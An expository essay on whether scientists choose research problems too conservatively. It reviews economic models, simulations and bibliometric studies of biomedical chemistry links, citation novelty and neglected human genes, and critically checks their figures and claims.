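# Conservatism, herding and risk aversion in scientists' choice of research problems

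## How scientists choose problems, and what would count as playing safe

Problem choice is a scientist's or research team's decision about which question to work on. In most of academic science, researchers choose their own questions within limits set by funders, employers and colleagues. Together, these choices determine which parts of the world people come to understand. Several studies of papers, patents and grant applications have concluded that researchers play safe by staying near what they already know, crowding onto popular topics, and passing over many questions that might have taught everyone more. Critics reply that scientists often have good reasons for not pursuing a question.

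The dispute has become more pressing because AI systems now propose research questions too. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes an experiment in which a person set the research area in a sentence or two. AI agents then followed a long written procedure to draw up 77 candidate questions over five runs, and in each run they picked one and carried the study through to a paper. People who disagree about whether to hand over such choices all point to weaknesses in human judgement. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, wants machines that choose their own topics, partly because he thinks human cognitive limits and social pressures hold science back. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, agrees that a machine has no reputation to protect and no career-long commitment to a theory, but he warns that a system trained on scientific papers also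 absorbs the fashions and omissions of the people who wrote them. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, would keep the choice with accountable people even if AI surpassed them at the core tasks of science, though they concede that human judgement can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests.

### What goes into a choice

Training and equipment shape much of a scientist's choice of problem before the scientist compares any questions. Doctoral students learn their adviser's methods and often take on the adviser's questions too. A laboratory's instruments and animals also make some questions easier to study than others. In Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*, the science editor Peter Rodgers quotes Jon Lorsch, then director of the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, on the handful of species, such as mice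 and fruit flies, that most biologists study. Lorsch sometimes worries that biologists are like the drunk who looks for his car keys under the street light because he can't see anywhere else.

Money and careers also influence which problems scientists choose. Researchers need grants to run a laboratory and publications to get a job. They also compete for credit under what economists and philosophers call the priority rule, by which the first person to make a discovery gets the recognition and the runner-up gets little or none. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* adds curiosity and outside demand for results as motives, with prizes and salary counting for somewhat less.

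Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, put several of these considerations into a small economic model. A scientist can carry on with ordinary work or join a race to solve one famous problem. Joining costs a fixed outlay F, for learning techniques and equipping the laboratory. It also means giving up ordinary research, at a rate x per unit of time for each unit of the scientist's "scientific capital" h (ability, staff, money and connections rolled into one number). The winner gets V and the losers get nothing. If the problem has difficulty d and everyone in the race has combined capital H, a scientist wins with probability h/H and the race lasts d/H on average, so the expected payoff from joining is

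(V − xd) × h/H − F.

In their example, three specialists in ancient languages might try to decode symbols from a cave. Alice has capital 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. With V = 20, d = 5, x = 1 and F = 4, each racer expects 15 times their share of the racers' total capital, minus 4. Alice alone would expect 11. If Bob joins her, she expects 6 and he expects 1, so he joins. Carol would then expect about −0.8, so she stays with her ordinary work. The problem is equally important for all three, but whether it is a good choice for Carol depends on what Alice and Bob have done.

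A research agenda is the set of questions that a field, funder or laboratory decides to pursue. Particle physicists need shared accelerators, so they set their agenda deliberately, agreeing on long-term goals and then persuading several governments to pay. Most of biology works from the bottom up, and an agenda there can persist without anybody defending it. Rodgers cites an analysis by Lixia Yao and colleagues, who found that past allocations shaped the distribution of US biomedical resources far more than current health needs did.

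### Conservatism, risk aversion and herding

"Playing safe" can mean several different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Conservatism here means a preference for questions close to what is already known that is stronger than their expected scientific value justifies. Suppose a biochemist can study either a protein her field knows well or one that nobody has studied, and both projects are equally likely to succeed. She is conservative if she would choose the familiar protein even when the unfamiliar one promised somewhat more scientific value. That choice would not avoid any risk, because her chance of success is the same either way.

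Risk aversion means preferring a more certain result to a less certain one of equal or higher expected value. For example, a marine biologist might turn down a risky experiment to catalogue the animals on an unmapped stretch of seabed, because the survey will almost certainly produce a paper. If the experiment had the higher expected value, he is risk-averse, but he isn't conservative, since the survey explores somewhere new.

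Herding means choosing a topic because others have chosen it, which concentrates effort on a few topics. Economists call this an information cascade when each person reasonably follows the earlier choices and ignores their own evidence. Scientists can herd towards new and speculative topics, as physicists did in December 2015 when they rushed to explain hints of an unknown particle. They can also crowd onto a problem without herding. Alice and Bob choose the same problem because each wants the prize, and in that model every extra competitor makes the problem less attractive.

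Researchers do not always separate these ideas. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, counts work as conservative if it brings steady, dependable credit, a definition that combines closeness to the known with low risk. She also says that no sharp line divides conservative from groundbreaking science. Her simulation is still useful because it shows how a community can become cautious without anyone deciding to be cautious. It starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking. A conservative laboratory succeeds 80 per cent of the time and earns one unit of credit per success. Risk-takers succeed less often, and some never do, but each success earns them between 2 and 20 units. In each round an old laboratory closes, and the most successful of a random sample sends out a student who founds a new one of the same type.

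If students inherit their adviser's success rate, this process can favour risk-takers, because the few who do very well place many students. But students may learn to take risks without learning how to succeed at them. When O'Connor lets the students of risk-takers draw a new success rate, the advantage moves to conservative lineages, because their methods pass on reliably. She offers this as a way conservatism could arise and does not claim to have measured it. Since conservatism could arise this way, a field's caution is only weak evidence that its scientists are timid.

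### The Matthew effect

In its broad sense, the "Matthew effect" is the tendency of already recognised scientists and papers to gain further recognition faster than others. The sociologist Robert Merton named it after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the early 1960s. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, he recalls that the laureates kept suggesting that famous scientists receive too much of the credit. His original paper, *The Matthew Effect in Science*, also considered how work by well-known authors becomes easier to notice and work by obscure ones harder. Later writers widened the term to cover the prestige of institutions and journals, as *Top performers and top journals* (2026) recounts.

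Quality alone probably doesn't explain why some scientists keep winning grants. Comparing applicants just above and just below a grant cut-off partly tests this, since they should be of nearly equal merit. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* cites one such study, in which the narrow winners went on to accumulate more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers. Winners had more resources for writing further applications, and some of the losers stopped applying.

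The Matthew effect concerns recognition, whereas herding concerns where people put their effort, and either can occur without the other. A laureate may collect honours for work that nobody follows up. But recognition can influence problem choice in at least two ways. First, people looking for their next question start from the papers they have noticed. Second, *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals* points out that successful scientists gain the power to judge other people's work by their own preferred principles, which can lead to intellectual conservatism.

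### One scientist's interest and everyone else's

In the example of Alice and Bob, Bob gains 1 by joining the race but cuts Alice's expected payoff from 11 to 6, so together they are 4 worse off than if he had stayed out. In the model, his joining also cuts the expected time to a solution by a third. That speed would easily justify the loss if they were working on a vaccine in an epidemic, but it may well not if they were studying symbols on a cave wall. Bob has no reason to weigh Alice's loss or the benefit of speed to society when he decides, because neither affects his own payoff.

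Self-interest can also leave too few people on a problem. Suppose 100 scientists each consider a project with a one-in-twenty chance of a major discovery. If they all try, the community can expect about five discoveries and is almost certain of at least one. But each scientist has a 95 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, so each would be better off letting the others take the risk. The sociologist James Evans argued in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015) that an investor can spread money over many risky ventures, but a scientist who lives from one project grant to the next can hardly spread risk over a career.

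Michael Strevens takes a more hopeful view of scientific self-interest. He has argued that the priority rule distributes scientists over research programmes in close to the best way, since latecomers to a crowded field can expect little credit. His later *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how that mechanism might fail.

Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argue in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* that scientists don't reward risk more generously because colleagues at a distance can see a published result but not how hard someone worked or how bold the project was. When a project yields nothing, they can't tell whether the scientist took a risk that failed or was lazy. So the community has to reward publications to encourage effort, which punishes scientists whose risky projects fail. Enormous rewards for the biggest discoveries could make up for this, but they would leave many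 competent people with very little. Scientists in this model avoid risky projects only because failure threatens their livelihoods.

Gross and Bergstrom give an example in which r is the chance that a project produces nothing publishable even with full effort. Effort e runs from 0 to 1, a project succeeds with probability e(1 − r), and a success is worth r on average, so expected output is er(1 − r). Output peaks at 0.25, when everyone puts full effort into projects with an even chance of failure. The reward system that scientists would choose for themselves yields only about 0.203. A planner who cared mainly about discoveries could get the full 0.25, but the scientists would be worse off. The model assumes identical scientists who each attempt a single project, so the gap of roughly a fifth is not an estimate for real science. Still, the example shows that "best for the community" is ambiguous,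 because the system scientists would vote for as a group may not be the one that produces the most knowledge.

### Too conservative compared with what?

To call scientists too conservative, a critic needs some idea of how much they would have gained by choosing other problems. That is much harder to estimate than whether they stick to familiar ones, because most untried questions may be worthless, and experienced researchers may be quite good at telling which.

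Suppose each question near existing work has an even chance of producing a result worth 1 unit, and each question far from it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of success. If success on a distant question is worth 10 units, that question is worth 0.1 on average, against 0.5 for a near one, and researchers who work only on near questions are choosing well. If success is worth 100 units, a distant question is worth 1 on average, and the same researchers are achieving half of what they could. An observer who knew only which questions they had worked on could not tell which case applied.

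Two outside experts raised this objection when Evans and his colleagues reported that biomedical researchers were growing more cautious as their fields matured. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, told Inside Science that an observational study had not yet established whether policy was pushing scientists towards conservative experiments or scientists were choosing them rationally on scientific grounds. The statistician John Ioannidis doubted that innovation has absolute value, and said that synthesis and stepwise progress sometimes matter more. He also thought current incentives were bad, so doubting the measurement does not require rejecting the complaint about funding.

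A project's outcome is also an unreliable guide to how bold it was. Alexander Fleming was doing routine bacteriology when mould contaminated his dishes and led him to penicillin. O'Connor contrasts him with Garrett Lisi, who proposed a hugely ambitious unifying theory that much of the physics community soon rejected. Judged by results, Fleming looks like the bolder scientist. Citations are similarly an imperfect measure of a project's value, because they track credit, which sometimes doesn't match scientific progress.

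### The projects that leave no trace

One way to get a benchmark is to see how the few researchers who chose risky problems fared. But the published record mostly leaves out projects that failed and projects that nobody began. Scientists' careers depend on their CVs, as Gross and Bergstrom note, and scientists don't list failed gambles there.

The distortion can be large. If 50 researchers choose near questions and publish 80 per cent of the time, while another 50 choose remote questions and publish 10 per cent of the time, journals will carry 40 near papers and 5 remote ones. A reader who counts them will conclude that 89 per cent of researchers played safe, when in fact they split evenly. If each remote paper also collects four times as many citations as a near one, remote questions will look four times as rewarding per paper, although they are only half as rewarding per attempt (0.4 against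 0.8, taking the citations to one near paper as 1). The reader therefore overestimates both how cautious scientists are and how many citations they lose by being cautious.

Projects that nobody began are even harder to account for. When a panel rejects an application, or a student drops an idea after an adviser disapproves, no paper shows that anyone wanted to do the work. We therefore can't tell from publications alone whether a field's scientists lack ambition or its funders refuse to pay for ambitious work. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and Evans list research proposals among the texts that a fuller analysis would need.

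Evans and his colleagues have also urged researchers to publish failed experiments. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, in which editors accept a study based on its design, before anyone knows the result. That should get more null results published. But Gross and Bergstrom warn that a researcher who needs peers to approve the design in advance may find it harder to pursue a hunch that those peers don't share.

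## Biomedical chemistry: how often researchers test new connections

Biomedical chemists study how drugs, hormones, proteins, toxins and other substances affect living things and one another. They can look further into a pair of chemicals that colleagues have already connected, or test a pair that nobody has connected before. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (preprint 2013; *American Sociological Review* 2015), Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans estimated how often researchers do each. They wanted to measure what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called the "essential tension" in research between working within a tradition and breaking away from it.

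### A network of chemicals

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans used MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical articles. The library's indexers label each article with the chemicals it concerns. They took the 6,455,756 abstracts from 1934 to 2008 that had at least two of these labels, and built a network linking any two chemicals that were labels on the same article. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and about 84.7 million links. Most of the analysis covers 1983 to 2008 because the library only introduced chemical labels in 1980.

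They then used an algorithm to divide the network into clusters, which roughly correspond to scientific subfields. The algorithm simulates a random walk from chemical to chemical along the links and groups together the chemicals among which the walk tends to linger.

Each link in a new article could then be compared with the network as it stood the year before, and assigned to one of five strategies:

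- A *jump* involves a chemical that is new to the network.
- A *new consolidation* joins two known chemicals from the same cluster for the first time.
- A *new bridge* joins two known chemicals from different clusters for the first time.
- A *repeat consolidation* returns to a known link within a cluster.
- A *repeat bridge* returns to a known link between clusters.

One of their examples of a new consolidation is a 2007 article on a small protein fragment that protects nerve cells against the toxin kainic acid. Both substances already belonged to the same neurobiological cluster, but no earlier article had linked them.

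Over the whole period, 85.8 per cent of links were repeats, 12.4 per cent were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8 per cent were jumps. These shares hardly changed from year to year, even though the number of distinct chemicals in the database grew about tenfold between 1980 and 2008. Untried links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008. Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists were not responding to the growing number of possibilities, and thought this would hold even if researchers could safely dismiss the vast majority of untried links as physically impossible or pointless.

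### Counting links and counting papers

According to *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015), a University of California, Los Angeles press release about the journal version, more than 60 per cent of papers contained no new connection. This figure makes researchers seem much less cautious than the preprint's 85.8 per cent does.

The two figures are compatible, because one is a share of papers and the other a share of links. A paper with three chemical labels contributes three links. If each link independently had a 14.2 per cent chance of being new (counting jumps), the chance that all three were repeats would be 0.858³, or about 63 per cent. Real links within a paper are not independent, so this only illustrates how the figures can fit together. The share of links also gives more weight to papers with more labels. A paper with ten labels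 contributes 45 links, fifteen times as many as a paper with three.

Some of the coverage confused links with papers. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reported that scientists were six times more likely to do "repeat" research than studies that create new links, but the preprint's six-to-one ratio is of links. If a little over 60 per cent of papers contain no new connection, the ratio of papers is nearer three to two. Chemistry World's *Innovation in biomedical chemistry found wanting* overstated novelty by calling the remaining papers, just under 40 per cent, "ground-breaking", though a paper only has to be the first to carry some pair of labels to be in that group.

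A repeated link can also contain an original idea. Doctors have long known that vitamin K counteracts the blood thinner warfarin. If a biochemist discovered an unsuspected mechanism behind this effect, her paper would count as a repeat, because the two chemicals had appeared together many times before. Conversely, a new link can be trivial if two largely unrelated substances happened to feature in the same experiment. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their method lets in some of these false relationships, and that the library's labelling practices varied over time. The 85.8 per cent is therefore best read as the share of pairings that were familiar, and the share of familiar ideas could be higher or lower.

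### Were researchers ignoring good opportunities?

Untried links accumulate as a network grows because n chemicals form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten times as many chemicals make about a hundred times as many pairs. Whether researchers should have responded to this growth depends on how many of those pairs were worth testing.

If one pair in every thousand is worth testing, ten times as many chemicals bring a hundred times as many worthwhile pairs, and researchers who keep to their old habits miss more and more of them. But if each chemical interacts in an interesting way with about 50 others, however many chemicals there are, ten times as many chemicals bring only ten times as many worthwhile pairs, and almost all the additional untried pairs are worthless. A field that published ten times as many links, in the same proportions as before, might then be keeping up. The ratio of 188 to 1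 is therefore alarming in the first case and fairly harmless in the second, and we can't tell from the network which case is true.

Foster and colleagues also built a simple model of how scientists choose. In the model, the ratio of repeated links to new links between known chemicals is

(ρ / ν) × (R / N).

Here N is the number of untried pairs and R is the total number of times known links have been published, so a link published 3,000 times adds 3,000 to R. The weights ρ and ν measure how strongly scientists favour repeats and new links, respectively, after accounting for how many of each are available. When the researchers fitted the model to the published record, it closely matched the observed choices, and ρ/ν rose sharply over the years. They interpreted the rise as a sign that scientists were concentrating increasingly on established knowledge.

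However, the "growing preference" for known links follows from the stable shares and the growing number of untried pairs, so it isn't separate evidence. The observed ratio stayed at about seven repeats to each new link, so if N grows faster than R, ρ/ν has to rise. If most of the untried pairs weren't real opportunities, scientists' preferences may not have changed.

*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found a similar stability in a wider set of facts, the published relations between compounds, genes and diseases. Scientists later combined only a small percentage of the possible pairs of these facts in new discoveries, and that percentage changed little over time. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of facts, but the literature has also grown exponentially, which seems to have kept the two in balance.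 Scientists combined facts faster when the original papers were close together in the citation network, which suggests that they were partly following the paths of earlier papers. Some of the missing combinations may be no loss, though, because the study lists negative results among the possible reasons for them, along with a lack of resources or interest.

Research on yeast gives a mixed picture too. In *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, He and Zhang (2009) traced three decades of discoveries about interactions between the proteins and genes of baker's yeast. They found that biologists preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. But biologists also tended to study the important subjects earlier, and despite their preference for the familiar, the most-studied subjects changed much more often than chance would predict.

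### Do new connections pay?

Foster and colleagues next used citations to measure what researchers gained by trying something new. Among papers published between 1983 and 2002, those using rarer strategies received more citations, on average, in the three years after publication.

They measured the rarity of a strategy by its "surprisal", −log p, where p is the strategy's probability in a given year according to their model. Each tenfold drop in probability went with 2.26 additional citations. Surprisal accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in average citations between strategies and years. Citations to individual papers vary far more than these averages, so this result is little help in predicting how any one paper will fare. The researchers also found that citations varied more among papers with rare strategies, some of which did very well while others attracted less attention than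 conventional work.

To work out whether the gamble was worth taking, Foster and colleagues sorted whole projects into three kinds. A repeat project contains no new links, a new project contains at least one new link but no new chemical, and a jump project contains at least one new chemical. Papers from these projects received 8.38, 11.00 and 12.90 citations on average. A project that never leads to a paper receives none, so the expected number of citations from starting a project is

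(chance of publication) × (average citations once published).

A risk-neutral scientist, meaning one who cares only about this average, would be indifferent between a repeat and a new project if

p(new) × 11.00 = p(repeat) × 8.38.

So a new project breaks even with a repeat if it succeeds 0.76 times as often (8.38/11.00), and a jump breaks even if it succeeds 0.65 times as often (8.38/12.90). If 80 per cent of repeat projects ended in a paper, new projects would need to succeed about 61 per cent of the time to break even, and jumps about 52 per cent.

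Foster and colleagues doubted that novel projects do as well as that, and concluded that repeating is probably the best way to collect citations. Foster said in *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests*, "Innovative research is a gamble whose payoff, on average, does not justify the risk."

This may well be right, but it assumes success rates that the study did not observe, since unpublished failures do not appear in MEDLINE. With an 80 per cent success rate, a repeat project receives 6.7 citations on average. A new project receives 5.5 if half of such projects succeed and 7.7 if 70 per cent do. That range of success rates seems quite plausible, at least to an outsider, so new projects could average either more or fewer citations than repeat projects.

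The true break-even point could also be higher for other reasons. The calculation is per project, but scientists have limited time. If new projects took one and a half times as long as repeats, they would earn fewer citations per year even if they succeeded just as often (11.00/1.5 is about 7.3, against 8.38). Better-equipped laboratories may also take on more of the new projects, in which case an ordinary laboratory that switched to them could expect fewer than 11 citations a paper.

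If the assumption is correct, scientists who try new links accept fewer citations on average for a small chance of a great many, which is the opposite of risk aversion. Foster and colleagues noticed this and were left wondering why scientists take as many risks as they do. If the assumption is wrong and new links earn more citations on average, then scientists who stick to repeats could be risk-averse. The calculation can't support claiming both that repeats earn the most citations on average and that scientists harm their own careers by being timid.

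### Prize winners

The researchers explained the puzzle by proposing that some scientists want more than a steady career. They compiled a list of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, ranging from the Nobel Prizes to an award for cellulose chemistry, and collected papers that the winners had published in the 30 years before their award. The winners' papers contained more jumps and more new consolidations than the literature as a whole, and so did the most highly cited papers.

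For the most prestigious awards, the additional new links were within clusters. Foster and colleagues suggest that a new link inside an established area gets the attention of everyone already working there, and may even change how they understand the area. The pattern therefore supports doing something new in a familiar area more than it supports moving as far from it as possible.

The comparison probably describes the winners accurately. The researchers matched papers to people partly by name, and any namesakes' papers they included by mistake would have made the winners look more ordinary than they were. But the comparison can't show that taking risks is a good way to win prizes, because a sample of winners leaves out scientists who took the same risks and failed. Future laureates may also have had more money or better colleagues, which made risks easier to take. Foster and colleagues leave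 open whether high achievers start more risky projects, have better foresight or are luckier.

### Looking for a faster way to explore

Even if repeating known connections serves scientists' careers, it could slow down science as a whole. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) tried to estimate by how much in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*. They again treated knowledge as a network, but drew on patents as well as papers over 30 years. In their model, the importance of a chemical is the number of links it has, and the difficulty of a problem is the distance it spans in the network. If A is linked to B, and B to C, but nobody has linked A to C, then testing A with C spans a distance of two.

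They inferred from the order in which links appeared that biomedical researchers typically explored the neighbourhood of important, well-connected molecules, and that this strategy became more conservative over time. Evans told Inside Science that he would have expected the reverse, with researchers starting with the important molecules and moving on to more distant connections once the returns near the centre began to fall.

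Rzhetsky and colleagues measured a strategy's efficiency by the number of experiments needed to uncover a given portion of the network. They used a supercomputer to test thousands of alternatives to the typical strategy on a sample of the network. The typical strategy did well early in exploration, when many experiments around a central molecule reveal something, but badly in mature fields. The more efficient strategies became riskier over time. Publishing failed experiments also improved efficiency in the simulations.

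A made-up example shows why both changes help. Suppose a hormone has 200 candidate partners nearby, and 100 of them really interact with it. Early experiments succeed half the time. Later, researchers have found 95 of the real partners and ruled out 95 of the other candidates. If they published the failures, ten candidates remain and five are real, so the next experiment still has an even chance. If they didn't, a newcomer faces 105 candidates, of which five are real, and has less than a one-in-twenty chance. A distant pairing with a one-in-ten chance is then the better experiment, but a newcomer who wants to work on a famous hormone may not know this.

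I find the argument for publishing failures the most convincing part of this work, because it holds almost regardless of how promising the distant links are.

The case for distant links depends much more on the model. On this measure, an experiment that re-examines a known link only lowers efficiency, because it uncovers nothing new. In practice, such experiments reveal errors and show how an effect works, and Foster and colleagues accept that studying a known relationship more deeply has its own value. The simulated strategies also explored a network made of links that were eventually published. Nobody knows how they would perform on unpublished links, which are the ones in dispute.

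Daniele Fanelli's objection, that scientists may be choosing cautiously for good scientific reasons, applies here too. Distance in the network doesn't distinguish between a pairing that researchers avoided because no funder would pay for it and one they avoided because the chemistry made it implausible. Fanelli's doubt was about the explanation, since he called the study impressive and its recommendations indisputable. John Ioannidis added in Inside Science that analyses on this scale are a black box, in which it is hard to see what is happening in single papers or smaller parts of the literature. The most direct way to settle the matter would be to test a batch of neglected links and count how many are real. Evans said at the time that his team had funding to do something like this, using robots to run the experiments and looking for potential cancer treatments.

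In *A crowded frontier*, Evans also offers an explanation of crowding that has little to do with careers. He argues that advances now circulate so quickly that scientists gather at the same frontier and can imagine only the same combinations of ideas and methods. If he is right, safer jobs would free scientists to try unusual combinations but would not make them more likely to think of any.

### Unusual combinations in other fields

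Chemical labels exist only for some sciences, so researchers have used the works that papers cite to compare all fields. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) analysed 17.9 million articles in the Web of Science, a large citation database. They assumed that a paper's references show which areas of knowledge it combines.

Their method looks at every pair of works in a paper's reference list and notes which two journals they come from. It then compares how often each pair of journals occurs in a given year with how often it would occur by chance. To find out what chance would produce, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the citations in the database. Each paper kept the number of citations it made and received, and their spread over time, but the partners changed. Each journal pair then gets a score:

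z = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling.

If a pair occurred 150 times, and shuffling gave an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, z would be 5. A positive score means the pairing is conventional, and a negative score means it is atypical. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

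Each paper thus has a range of scores, and Uzzi and colleagues used two of them. The median shows how conventional the paper's pairings typically are. The 10th percentile shows whether its more unusual pairings are rarer than expected by chance. If they are, the paper has what Uzzi and colleagues call "tail novelty".

Most papers were very conventional by the first measure. In the 1990s half of them had a median above 99.5, and only 2.67 per cent had a median below zero. The typical median had been 69.0 in the 1980s, but the increase may not mean that scientists became more conventional, because scores of this kind tend to rise as a database grows. If every count doubled, z would rise by a factor of roughly 1.4 with no change in scientists' habits. Scientists look somewhat more adventurous by the second measure, with about 41 per cent of papers showing tail novelty in each decade.

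The researchers then looked at "hit" papers, the 5 per cent with the most citations eight years after publication. For papers published between 1990 and 2000, these were the hits per 100 papers:

| | With tail novelty | Without tail novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Median conventionality in the upper half | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Median conventionality in the lower half | 5.33 | 2.05 |

Papers that added a few unusual pairings to a very conventional base did best, with nearly twice the overall rate of 5 in 100. The pattern held across fields and decades, and for both single authors and teams. Teams of three or more were 37.7 per cent more likely than single authors to include unusual pairings. Citations peaked for papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality.

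The most successful mixture appeared in only 6.7 per cent of papers, so it supplied only about an eighth of all hits. Conventional papers without tail novelty made up 44 per cent of papers and supplied about half of the hits. A scientist who writes conventional papers of this kind therefore has a slightly better than average chance of writing a hit, which fits badly with the idea that important work mostly comes from unconventional research.

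Uzzi and colleagues suggest that the mixture does so well because papers benefit from being in the mainstream, where other scientists are already paying attention, while still having something distinctive. New ideas can also be hard to absorb, so authors may deliberately present them in familiar terms. Their example is Newton, who set out his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry although his new calculus had been important in developing them.

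But that example also shows a weakness in the measure. References reflect how authors chose to present their work, which may differ from how they arrived at it. A daring project could lead to a paper with a conventional reference list, and a routine one could cite a distant journal without drawing on it. As with the prize winners, the result describes successful papers well but is a less reliable guide to which projects to start.

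Uzzi and colleagues followed citations for eight years, whereas the calculation for biomedical chemistry counted only three. The shorter period would understate the reward for new connections if other scientists took longer to notice or accept them. If, to use invented totals, a repeat paper collected 20 citations over fifteen years and a new one 32, new projects would break even if they succeeded 0.63 times as often as repeats, instead of 0.76. The actual size of any correction is unknown. Even if the long-term reward is larger, a scientist on a three-year contract might do better to repeat, because the later citations would come too late to help with the next job.

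## Human genes: why most remain little studied

Nobody knows how many of the untried pairs of chemicals were worth trying. Human genes allow a better test of whether scientists overlook promising problems. People have about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins, and researchers can now examine nearly all of them in one experiment, whether or not anyone has written about them. If a gene keeps turning up in such experiments but hardly anyone studies it, biologists may be neglecting a gene worth studying.

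A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in those with a particular disease or trait. A gene-expression study identifies which genes are more or less active in one kind of tissue than in another, for example in diseased lungs than in healthy ones. In a CRISPR screen, researchers use a gene-editing method to disable genes one at a time in living cells and see what changes. Protein-interaction studies look for proteins that stick to one another. Researchers call a gene that stands out in any of these genome-wide experiments a "hit".

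### Predicting how many papers a gene has

The number of papers about a human gene is quite predictable from the gene's physical, chemical and biological features. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) gathered 430 such features for 12,948 genes, including the gene's length, its protein's electric charge and its activity in various tissues. They trained a statistical model on 90 per cent of the genes, used it to predict the number of papers about the other 10 per cent, and repeated this with hundreds of random splits. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the model put the genes in exactly the right order and 0 that its order was no better than chance. With only 15 of the features, the correlation was 0.61.

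Biologists had already suspected that all 15 features affect how easy a gene is to study by traditional methods. A protein that cells make in large amounts, for example, is easier to find. But several of the features measure how badly people or cells tolerate damage to the gene, and a gene that the body needs is presumably worth studying. So the model's success doesn't show that convenience alone made genes popular.

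Knowing a gene's history improves the prediction a good deal. When Stoeger and colleagues added the year of the first paper on each gene, the correlation rose to 0.75. The 16 per cent of genes that scientists had described by 1991 accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. Adding the number of papers on related genes in other organisms to the original features raised the correlation to 0.87. Research on animals and microbes seems to have led scientists to many human genes, since the first papers on those genes cited research on non-human genes unusually often. The influence could also run the other way, because biologists interested in a human gene often study the mouse version.

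In pairs of closely related genes with similar chemistry, such as AKT1 and AKT2, the gene numbered 1 tends to have more papers than the gene numbered 2. This seems to be because researchers began studying it earlier, though they may have found it earlier because cells use it more.

The inequality in research on human proteins barely changed between 2013 and 2022. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, measured it with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (every protein has the same amount of literature) to 1 (one protein has all of it). The coefficient was 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022. The amount of literature on a protein in 2013 predicted how much it would gain afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Little-known proteins did gain ground in one sense, because the literature on the median protein grew by a factor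 of two and a half while the average doubled.

### Does attention follow importance?

The attention a gene receives partly reflects its importance. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most studied genes were around three to five times more likely to be ones whose loss seriously harms people, or ones that association studies had linked to a disease or trait. But they received 13 times as much attention as the least studied genes.

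If every important gene deserved the same effort, a group with five times as many important genes would deserve five times the attention, and the popular genes would be getting about two and a half times their share. If the popular group had only three times as many important genes, it would be getting over four times its share. These estimates are rough because some important genes matter more than others. TP53, which is involved in many cancers, may well deserve far more work than a gene that slightly raises the risk of one uncommon disease.

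Spending by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, follows a similar pattern. A gene's features and the dates of the first reports on its relatives in other organisms together predicted the money spent on it with a rank correlation of 0.70. Database records of the gene's role in disease gave a correlation of only 0.43 by themselves, and adding them to the other information raised the correlation from 0.70 to just 0.73.

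Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, pooled gene-expression data from more than 41,000 patients with 104 conditions. They checked whether the genes with the strongest evidence for a role in each condition also had the most papers about that role. The rank correlation between strength of evidence and number of papers was −0.003, and it was 0.017 when they used evidence from association studies instead.

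One explanation is the way biologists interpret their results. A genome-wide experiment may yield hundreds of hits, so researchers use software to look up what each gene is already known to do, then follow up the genes with known functions. Their findings go into the same databases, which makes those genes even easier to identify in later experiments and leaves the others without entries.

The problem is probably less severe than these near-zero correlations suggest. Haynes and colleagues counted only pairs of genes and diseases with at least ten papers, and their main source of publication counts listed at most 261 genes per disease. This left out the genes that nobody studies, and leaving out one end of a scale usually weakens a correlation. Gene activity is also an imperfect benchmark. Rodriguez-Esteban and Jiang (2017), in *Differential gene expression in disease*, had planned to treat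 expression data as the "ground truth" for judging the literature. They abandoned this plan when they found that the expression data agreed better with the literature if they counted only large changes in activity.

Yeast provides a cleaner benchmark, because biologists have deleted its roughly 6,000 genes one by one and measured the harm. He and Zhang used these measurements and found that biologists tended to study important genes earlier. For research on protein interactions, the correlation was only 0.28, and it fell to 0.13 after they accounted for important genes having more interactions to discover. Importance therefore had some influence on what biologists studied, but other factors mattered more.

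Neglecting a gene can delay medically useful findings. C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, yet for a long time nobody followed it up. Researchers eventually found that it helps regulate the junctions that hold the gut's lining together. Khatri's group linked another obscure gene, PTK7, to lung cancer, and by 2018 a drug aimed at its protein had completed a first safety trial in patients. However, advocates of neglected genes chose to report these successes, and nobody has counted the obscure genes that were studied without useful results.

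### Where neglected genes drop out

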